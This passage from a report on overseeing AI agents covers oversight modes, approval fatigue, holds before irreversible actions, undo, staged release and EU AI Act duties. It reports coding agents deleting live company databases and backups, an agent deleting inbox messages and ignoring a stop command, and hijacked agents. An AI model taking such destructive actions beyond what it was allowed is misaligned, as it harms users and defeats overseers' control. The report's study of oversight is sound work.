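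Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company started to separate test databases from live ones, improved its rollback tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases deals with the main weakness, since the agent had been testing its work on the database that held the live records.

A similar failure in April 2026 did much more damage. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the same command also wiped the backups held by the company's cloud provider, and that the company's service was down for 30 hours. Neither Lemkin nor PocketOS could realistically have stopped the deletion once it began. Lemkin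 recovered his data quickly because his agent's command had left a copy untouched.

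## Live monitoring and later review of AI agents

Live monitoring would probably not have saved Lemkin's database. It is also getting harder, because AI agents now work for hours without a person, often several at a time, and nobody can watch them all. Overseers are therefore shifting much of their work to before an agent starts and after it finishes.

### How much an agent can do alone

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined its measure, the time horizon, as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The horizon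 is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR originally found that it was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra reported that the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours in January 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

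An agent with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time at jobs that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the agent itself may need far less time. The horizon is therefore a better guide to how much work an overseer will have to check than to how long the overseer will wait. If an agent finishes a 12-hour job in two hours, its overseer waits two hours and then has to review output that would have taken a skilled person one and a half working days to produce.

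The 12-hour horizon is also a rough figure. Cotra noted that its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the times humans would take on the longest tasks were often estimates. METR has since added longer tasks. Models also do worse when success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

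The work done by OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to company figures that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Watching all of this work live, one agent at a time, would take a researcher nearly 46 hours a day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

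The agents still need checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October they succeeded unaided on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

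### Gates and switches

People often describe an overseer as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without agreeing on what either phrase means. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test of whether the system would produce an output if the person did nothing.

A person is in the loop if the system would not produce an output without them. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if the system would produce an output anyway but they could prevent, change or override it.

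Suppose one drone waits for its overseer's approval before taking off, and another takes off unless its overseer objects within ten seconds. If both overseers fall asleep, the first drone stays on the ground and the second takes off. Yet a well-known scale of automation puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if the second drone were only slightly more independent.

One person can have several roles in controlling the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. When the car brakes in an emergency, the driver is neither, because the braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene.

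Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for the corrective role, and only when the person is prepared and able to reduce the system's risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" for every decision and does so without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They argue that such unthinking approval could satisfy European data-protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, whereas the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

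This is partly a matter of definition, since an official who carefully reads each refusal before approving it may prevent as many errors as a colleague who monitors from outside. Baum and Laux accept that one person can do both jobs, but they worry that a person who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

### Three times to intervene

Within the corrective role, Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by when the person can intervene. The table adds how each one typically fails.

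| Mode | What the overseer sees | When they can act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | The system at work, for example on a dashboard | Before a decision takes effect | The system is too fast, or the overseer's attention drifts |
| Asynchronous | Records of past decisions, often only some of them | After those decisions take effect, in time to change later ones | Harm has already happened, or the review changes nothing |
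| Anticipatory | The planned task, its limits and the results of earlier runs | Before the system operates, and between runs | The limits miss a case, or the system does not keep to them |

Whether oversight is synchronous or asynchronous depends on whether the overseer can still stop a decision before it takes effect, not on how much time passes. Suppose the eligibility software decides 200 cases overnight and an official reviews them the next morning. If the refusal letters go out only after her review, she can still stop each refusal, and Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". If the letters went out at midnight, the same review is asynchronous, and she can only change how the software treats later applicants.

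However, an overseer who is too late to change a decision may still be able to prevent its harm. Lemkin was too late for synchronous oversight but could still restore his data. A later review can prevent much of the harm while the correction window is open, but it cannot help an overseer whose drone has already hit the ground.

Anticipatory oversight is the only mode that works for cases like emergency braking. The driver cannot intervene in the moment but may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Ordinary design also limits what a system does, so Baum and Laux count a limit as oversight only if it concerns a particular use of the system and somebody can revise it after seeing the results. The research head who sets her agent's agenda, and has to answer for it, is exercising anticipatory oversight.

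### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Most studies of oversight last an hour or so. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course's 159 students used an AI learning assistant to work through exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. This oversight was asynchronous because the students had already received the answers.

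The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires, and held workshops after six and twelve weeks. In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors questioned whether their feedback had any effect. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". They also found the work repetitive, although they thought the workload was manageable and liked being free to choose how they did it.

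The questionnaires included ratings of mastery, which here covers how well people understand the AI and their own role, and whether they get feedback on their performance. Mastery rose for only one tutor between weeks 5 and 9, although it normally grows with practice.

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the tutors' screen, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students, and receive comments on their own feedback. At the same time, they summarised the tutors' feedback so far in new instructions for the assistant, mainly to explain context more briefly and give away less in its hints.

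Ratings of mastery then rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. This would be unusual by chance, but the study cannot show what caused the rises because the new features and the assistant's new behaviour were introduced together, there was no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the changes. Faas and colleagues treat the ratings as supplementary evidence because eight people are too few for statistical tests.

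Doubt about impact persisted in the second workshop, where all eight tutors raised it and one described the effect of their work as "not always so visible". A tutor had noticed the assistant behaving differently, but one revision didn't convince them that their feedback regularly led to improvements.

The tutors felt they had little control, and they were largely right. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so their comments changed the assistant only once in the three months. A fault reported in the first weeks was corrected about two months later, and one reported after week 9 was not corrected during the study. Making the screen more satisfying without using the feedback more often could have led the tutors to overestimate their control.

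Some tutors worked around the problem. One intervened directly through the new messages to students, which gave the tutor "more authority to judge" where the assistant was going wrong. Another wrote corrections for the AI in the same message box, although the box was not meant for that.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one realised they had treated the same behaviour as a fault in one conversation and as good in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because someone with authority over the course has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until then, even responding immediately to every comment might only make the assistant change back and forth.

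### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first to delegate whole tasks to agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did much of the work before a run. They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete, although some accepted the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided large jobs into small ones, partly to make the results easier to check. When an agent kept misunderstanding the plan, one developer would write the crucial piece of code and let the agent do the rest.

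The developers rarely watched the agent during a run. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked at its logs mostly skimmed them. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

They discussed review after the run more than any other form of oversight. They compared the new code with the old, ran tests, and sometimes read every line. Reading was slow because they had not written the code, and each time the agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to check everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

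To save time, many developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations to an unmanageable amount of information. That seems fair, but trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects gives developers the least protection where they are least able to notice a mistake.

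Reviewing code after a run is often still synchronous oversight in Baum and Laux's sense. If the code does nothing until the developer accepts it, the developer can spend a day reviewing it and still prevent any harm. When an agent has access to a live database, its overseer doesn't have this time, because the agent's commands take effect during the run.

The interviews may not describe how people oversee today's agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Agents can now attempt much longer tasks, which gives an early mistake more time to spread but also makes constant watching less practical. The researchers also asked separately about work before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the findings are divided that way.

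### Approval fatigue

Many agents pause to ask for permission before they continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these requests often weaken the human control they seem to guarantee. People who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. If 16 agents each asked for permission once every ten minutes, their overseer would get a request about every 38 seconds.

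Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs skill in the underlying work, a current understanding of what the agent is doing, and the habit of questioning its claims. People maintain these by doing the work, which they hand over to the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most.

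They also describe a possible feedback loop when developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve anything that reads well, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat an approval as evidence that the action was right.

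Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while a person overseeing an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since a tired overseer may not read them and they can be wrong.

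The argument about fatigue is stronger than the one about lasting damage to skills. Developers' shortcuts and the tutors' boredom both fit the idea that people stop reading closely when there is too much to read. But some of the evidence for declining skills comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and the training loop is a prediction. Some tutors even said that reviewing conversations had taught them about language models or their own way of helping students. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this too, because overseers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards.

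### The case for later review

Later review scales better than live monitoring. The students in the tutor study had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for anyone to follow live, but the tutors could skip most of them and choose which to read. A reviewer can also compare many decisions and notice a pattern that no single decision would show, such as an agent turning away mostly students.

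Reviewing only a small share of the records catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. The tutors' minimum workload was 40 conversations a week. If they had picked 40 different conversations at random and recognised every fault, they would have had an 87 per cent chance each week of seeing a fault that affected one conversation in 20. For a fault that affected one in 1,000, the chance would have been about 4 per cent, and finding it would have taken about 25 weeks on average, longer than the course lasted. The tutors also did not choose at random. They valued the new filter because it let them pick more interesting conversations, which were not necessarily the ones with the most serious faults.

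Later review also gives people more time to think. A live overseer may have seconds to decide, while a reviewer can read the whole record, look up the rules and ask a colleague. Faas and colleagues also point out that live monitoring is often uneventful, which lets attention drift. But later review is repetitive, and the tutors found that tiring too. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't come from a direct comparison, since Faas and colleagues studied only later review and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study hardly monitored live at all.

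Mitchell and colleagues are less willing to give up live oversight. They argue that people have to assess an agent's actions as it works, because some mistakes are irreversible and reviewing the output alone will miss others. But they also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, which would reduce interruptions. The two recommendations are compatible if the unit has no effect on the outside world until the review is over. For example, a coding agent can work for hours on a separate copy of a program and wait for its overseer to accept the result. But if an agent sends emails or makes payments as it works, errors add up until someone reviews them, and some will be impossible to undo by then.

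## Design measures for immediate and delayed consequences

Having an agent work on a separate copy gives its overseer more time. Other measures shorten a delay or reduce the damage that builds up during it. Which measures are worth having depends mostly on how soon the consequences arrive.

### Fast consequences

A hold before an irreversible action deliberately lengthens the execution delay. The system prepares the action, such as deleting a database, and waits for a person to confirm it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends waiting for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also recommends a preview of the whole plan before the agent starts.

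Designers have to decide which AI actions to hold for human approval. They need to hold enough to prevent irreversible damage, but not so many that reviewers develop approval fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and asks a person about the rest. An action's category depends on how much damage it could do and whether it can be undone.

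Reversibility is hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 operations that AI agents can perform, such as editing a file or sending a message. In their draft ratings, 172 were hard enough to reverse that a person should approve them. When Sufi later rated 148 of the operations again with an AI's help, the new rating matched the draft for 75 and was stricter for 67.

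Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have paused the agent. In 29 of the runs, an attacker had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their rules would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing data. All 11 additional pauses came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have paused the agent for approval 1,904 times, or more than once for every five actions. The simpler rule would have paused it almost exactly as often.

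A replay cannot show how a person would have responded to each request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved or refused every action themselves, some left this to an AI reviewer, and others wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or require the agent to ask first.

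People who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. People who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent, and the AI reviewer blocked 54 per cent, though the margins of error are wide. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them.

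A hold gives people time to refuse bad actions, but even the most successful group in Yan's experiment let about two in five through. One reason may be that a request can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the cumulative consequences of the agent's earlier actions.

An undo function keeps the correction window open after the action, as it did for Lemkin's database. For an exact undo, Waghmare and Sufi require that somebody saved the complete earlier state, that the overseer can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Under these conditions, nobody can undo a sent email.

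Undo also becomes less useful as time passes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had written since the agent's edit. Merging the two versions worked if the changes were in separate paragraphs but not if they overlapped. An overseer may easily reverse a mistake found after ten minutes, but after three months a whole department may have based its work on it.

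A rate limit reduces how much a system can do before somebody corrects it, without changing any delay. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. With a cap of ten a second, it would have made 27,000 trades instead of 4 million. But the cap would also have slowed the router on busy days when nothing was wrong. A rate limit also doesn't help when a single action can cause a disaster.

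Staged release reduces harm in a similar way. At Amazon's count of nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, about 42 drones take off in the ten minutes that overseers might need to react to a software fault. If new software ran on only 1 per cent of flights at first, a drone would take off with it every 24 minutes, and probably none would in those ten minutes. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue more generally in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people should widen an AI agent's scope only where evidence supports, among other things, failure detection and safe recovery.

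The first stage has to last longer than the feedback delay. If a benefits office tries new eligibility rules on a tenth of its cases for a week and receives no appeals, it has learned almost nothing. If it waits the full 90 days, a fault that would have caused 360 wrong refusals causes 36. But a good change then reaches most applicants three months late, and in the meantime the office treats similar people differently, which may not be lawful.

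An automatic stop almost eliminates the correction delay, but only for faults that somebody anticipated. The stop must work independently of the system it stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose enforcing such limits in separate software that the agent's actions must pass through, so that safety does not depend on the agent obeying them.

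Designers also have to decide what a system should do when it is stopped. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall, which was the problem in Oregon. The main drawback of automatic stops is false alarms, because staff who see too many tend to switch the automatic stop off or restart the system without checking it.

### Slow consequences

An early indicator is something an overseer can measure soon to get a provisional prediction of an outcome they would otherwise learn about much later. For example, a sudden rise in refusals the day after a software change may predict many successful appeals three months later.

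That answer can miss a faulty change or flag a sound one. Suppose an office makes 50 changes a year, five of them faulty. Refusals jump in the first week after four of the faulty changes, but also after nine of the 45 sound ones, because of seasonal work or a new batch of applications. The office then gets 13 alarms, of which only four are real, and no alarm for the fifth faulty change. If it reversed every change that set off an alarm, it would mostly reverse sound ones, so an alarm is better used as a reason to check actual cases.

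A more serious problem arises when improving the indicator does not improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. Similarly, if managers in a benefits office judge staff by the number of complaints, complaints may fall because complaining has become harder. The only protection is to compare the indicator with the real outcome once that outcome is known.

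Scheduled outcome reports make that comparison possible. The office publishes them on fixed dates, such as 30, 90 and 180 days after each change, whether or not anyone has complained. This limits how long the outcomes they cover can go unreported. Each report should also list recent changes whose effects have not yet appeared, since overlooking these leads people to overcorrect. The evidence for such reports is indirect and comes from the students who needed to see correct answers before they relied more on a good AI adviser than a bad one, and from the tutors who seldom saw what their reviews achieved. The reports take work to prepare because somebody has to find out what happened to people who have moved, given up or stopped answering the phone.

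Records that link each outcome to its decision and decision-maker shorten the correction delay by making the cause faster to find. If every refusal letter identifies each rule and software version that affected it, an official who receives an appeal can rule out most of the 90 changes made since the summer. The record should also show who approved the change, what they could see at the time, and how long they had. Otherwise that person could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for an outcome they had little control over. Such records take up storage, hold private data about applicants, and let managers monitor staff closely.

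Audits of refused cases provide feedback that might otherwise never arrive. Auditors need to choose cases at random and speak to some of the applicants, because the files may be wrong. If the software failed to register Marie Noon's disability, as her attorney claimed, a reviewer who saw only her file would have found nothing to correct.

Staff turnover can lengthen a correction delay by months if nobody in the office knows why a rule exists or has the authority to change it. Giving each change a named owner helps, provided that ownership passes to the next person in the post. At the handover, the new owner would receive a list of past decisions whose outcomes are still unknown. She would have to answer for what the office does about those decisions from then on, though she would not become morally responsible for her predecessor's having made them. The measure looks easy to introduce, but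 people may be reluctant to take a post that comes with somebody else's unfinished problems, and evidence that the measure works is hard to find.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Planted test errors give reviewers quick feedback in jobs where real feedback takes months. The office inserts a fictional case with a known mistake among the real ones and afterwards tells the reviewer whether they caught it. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For a drone overseer, the test would have to be a simulated emergency on the screen.

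If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the office can estimate that they catch about 80 per cent of real errors, provided that the planted errors are similar to the real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, and the time they spend on them does not help any applicant. There is also a small risk that a fictional refusal enters the live system.

Workload limits can be calculated from the number of cases and the time each one needs. An official with ten minutes for 200 cases has three seconds for each. If each case needs five minutes, the same list takes nearly 17 hours, so the office has to hire more reviewers, hold decisions for longer or check only a sample. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that one way such systems fail is that oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene.

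Reducing the number of requests is not enough to make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the people who wrote the rules were more likely to approve an overreaching action than those who decided on every request. Their total time, including the time spent writing the rules, was not reliably lower.

The evidence is weakest for asking people to reflect on their responsibility before they approve something. Yan's participants all judged examples of each kind of consequence before the simulated day began, and many still approved overreaching actions. They were reflecting on consequences in general, some time before the decision, so a prompt at the moment of approval might work better. But people could learn to click through it, as they do with most warnings.

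In a more promising version, the official would write what she is deciding and why, for example "refuse, because income is above the limit". People who gave a computer a specific instruction were more likely to judge that they had caused the result, and people who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for a drone crash. Neither finding shows that these people make better decisions, but the written reason would at least help whoever has to trace the refusal later.

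### Raising control or only the feeling of it

When an official approves a change to the eligibility software, the screen may show "Change saved" within a second. The quick message makes her feel, correctly, that she has saved the change, but she may well extend that feeling to the effects on applicants, which are still months away.

Delaying the message would lower her sense of control without giving her more control. It would be better to add what is still unknown: "Change saved. No outcomes known yet. First file check on Friday, appeals report on 1 December."

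The table compares the likely effects of several measures on actual and felt control. Most entries for felt control are predictions based on experiments with much shorter delays.

| Measure | Actual control | Felt control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop with a well-chosen threshold | Higher over the outcome | Possibly lower, because a machine acts |
| Undo function that staff have tested | Higher | Higher, if the overseer knows about it |
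| List of changes whose effects have yet to appear | Higher | Probably higher |
| Random audit of refusals | Higher, if the office acts on the results | Possibly lower at first, as hidden errors appear |
| Instant "Change saved" message | No change | Probably higher |
| Stop button that nobody could press in time | No change | Probably higher |
| Pointless second option on an approval screen | No change | Probably higher, along with felt responsibility |

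Measures that raise only the feeling of control can still be useful. An overseer who feels involved may pay more attention, and she can see from the "Change saved" message that she doesn't need to press the button again. These measures do harm when she or her managers treat the feeling as evidence of actual control. Zhu and Cai warn against the similar mistake of treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

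A drill can separate the two groups of measures, but asking overseers how much control they feel will not. The office could put a faulty rule into a test copy of the software, without telling the reviewers which rule it is, and time how long they take to suspend it. If they are no faster with a new screen than with the old one, the new screen has not given them more control over that kind of fault, even if they prefer it.

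### A design for the drone

The drone needs automatic protection for the first few seconds, because an overseer could hardly notice, understand and stop a four-second fall. In this design, the motors may switch off only if a height sensor and an independent contact switch on the landing legs both indicate that the drone is on the ground. The times and thresholds are illustrative.

If the sensors disagree, the drone hovers and alerts its overseer within one second. The overseer then has 30 seconds, instead of four, to send it back, choose another landing place or let it continue. If nobody responds, the drone flies to a preset emergency site and descends slowly until the contact switch closes, so inattention causes a late parcel rather than a crash.

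The fleet needs its own threshold. Suppose the sensors disagree for a harmless reason on one flight in 1,000, or six times a day. If every disagreement grounded the fleet, staff would probably begin restarting it without investigating. The design therefore stops all take-offs only after three disagreements in the same hour. If harmless disagreements were equally likely at any time of day, they would cause a false stop about once every 19 days. Waiting for the third disagreement is acceptable only because each of the drones stays in the air.

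Collisions call for a stricter rule. If a drone registers an impact or loses contact for five seconds, all take-offs from the same delivery centre stop immediately, and two people have to agree before take-offs resume. In Tolleson, this rule would have kept the second drone on the ground if the first had registered its collision with the crane or lost contact.

New software runs on 1 per cent of flights for ten days, on routes away from homes. That gives about 600 flights, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 200 flights. The chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights is only about 6 per cent, so the sensors and automatic stops have to remain after the trial. The sensors add weight, hovering drains the battery, and every false stop delays deliveries.

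### A design for the benefits office

The benefits office has more time, and its main problem is detecting errors. Suppose it refuses 40 applicants every working day, and a software change on a Monday makes four of those refusals wrong. Without special measures, the office might learn of this from appeals after 90 days. The table shows an alternative, again with illustrative figures.

| When | What the office does | What it does if there is a problem |
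|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Runs the new software on 500 old cases with known answers | One unexplained new refusal stops the release |
| First week, then every week | Holds each refusal letter for five working days and checks ten random refusals a day | Three wrong refusals in a week suspend all refusals that depend on the change |
| Day 30 | Telephones 40 randomly chosen applicants whom it has refused | Two wrong refusals start an investigation |
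| Day 90 | Reports on appeals and compares them with the earlier checks | The owner must explain any difference in writing |
| Day 180 | Reports on the remaining appeals | The owner closes the case or passes it to a successor |

In the first week, the ten daily checks will find five of the 20 wrong refusals on average. There is about a 92 per cent chance that they will find at least three, which is enough to suspend the refusals. The office can then withdraw all 20 before anyone receives one, because it holds each letter for five working days. If about 1 per cent of refusals were wrong without a faulty change, the checks would cause a false alarm in roughly one week in 70.

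The 92 per cent estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong refusal they see. If planted test errors show that they recognise only 80 per cent, the chance of suspending the refusals in the first week falls to about 80 per cent. The office would then know to check more files or give reviewers more time.

The weekly checks can still miss rare faults. If the change causes only one wrong refusal a day, the checks have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. The telephone calls and appeals reports provide further chances to find the fault, and the calls can also reveal errors caused by information missing from the file.

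The daily checks take three hours and 20 minutes at 20 minutes a file, and two officials could share them. The hold also makes people whom the office has rightly refused wait another week before they can appeal or look for other help. If someone already has cover, the office has to keep paying for it during that week. Approvals go out immediately, so the hold does not affect eligible people whom the software identifies correctly.

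### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems include versions of several of these measures. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias.

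artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The requirement that logs identify the people who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so a benefits system could meet this article without recording who approved a refusal.

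The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which must be at least six months.

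Monitoring after release is mainly the provider's job. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, one purpose is to let providers take corrective action promptly.

The amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026 postponed most of these duties but not the monitoring.

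| Article | Subject | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Human oversight | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Use, oversight and storage of logs | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Monitoring after release | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act largely leaves drones to aviation law, whose future rules on AI must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Eligibility software that only applies rules written by people may also fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

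Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms that Article 72 has applied since August 2026, but the article's practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful. Providers have to monitor their systems' compliance with requirements that are not yet in force, and most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not in force either. The Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans are not due until 2 September 2027.

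Systems already on the market before the main rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. An old AI system that wrongly refuses benefits could therefore run for almost four more years before these requirements apply to it.

Article 72 addresses late harm most directly, because it requires providers to look for problems throughout a system's life instead of waiting for complaints. Article 12 helps people trace a late outcome to its cause. Article 14 mostly covers the period of use, although the power to reverse an output can still help after a decision has taken effect. Article 26 limits the correction delay by requiring deployers to suspend a system, but only once they have reason to believe it is risky.

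The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short when harm is slow to appear. An office with the same appeal deadlines as in the US benefits example could delete its logs after six months, just as the first appeals succeeded. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose arguably obliges such an office to keep them for longer. None of the four articles sets a maximum time for discovering harm, requires random audits of refusals, or makes a named person answerable after staff change.

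US rules on medical devices, including software that counts as a device, set firmer deadlines. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. But both periods start when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so they do not limit how long a harmful fault can go unnoticed.
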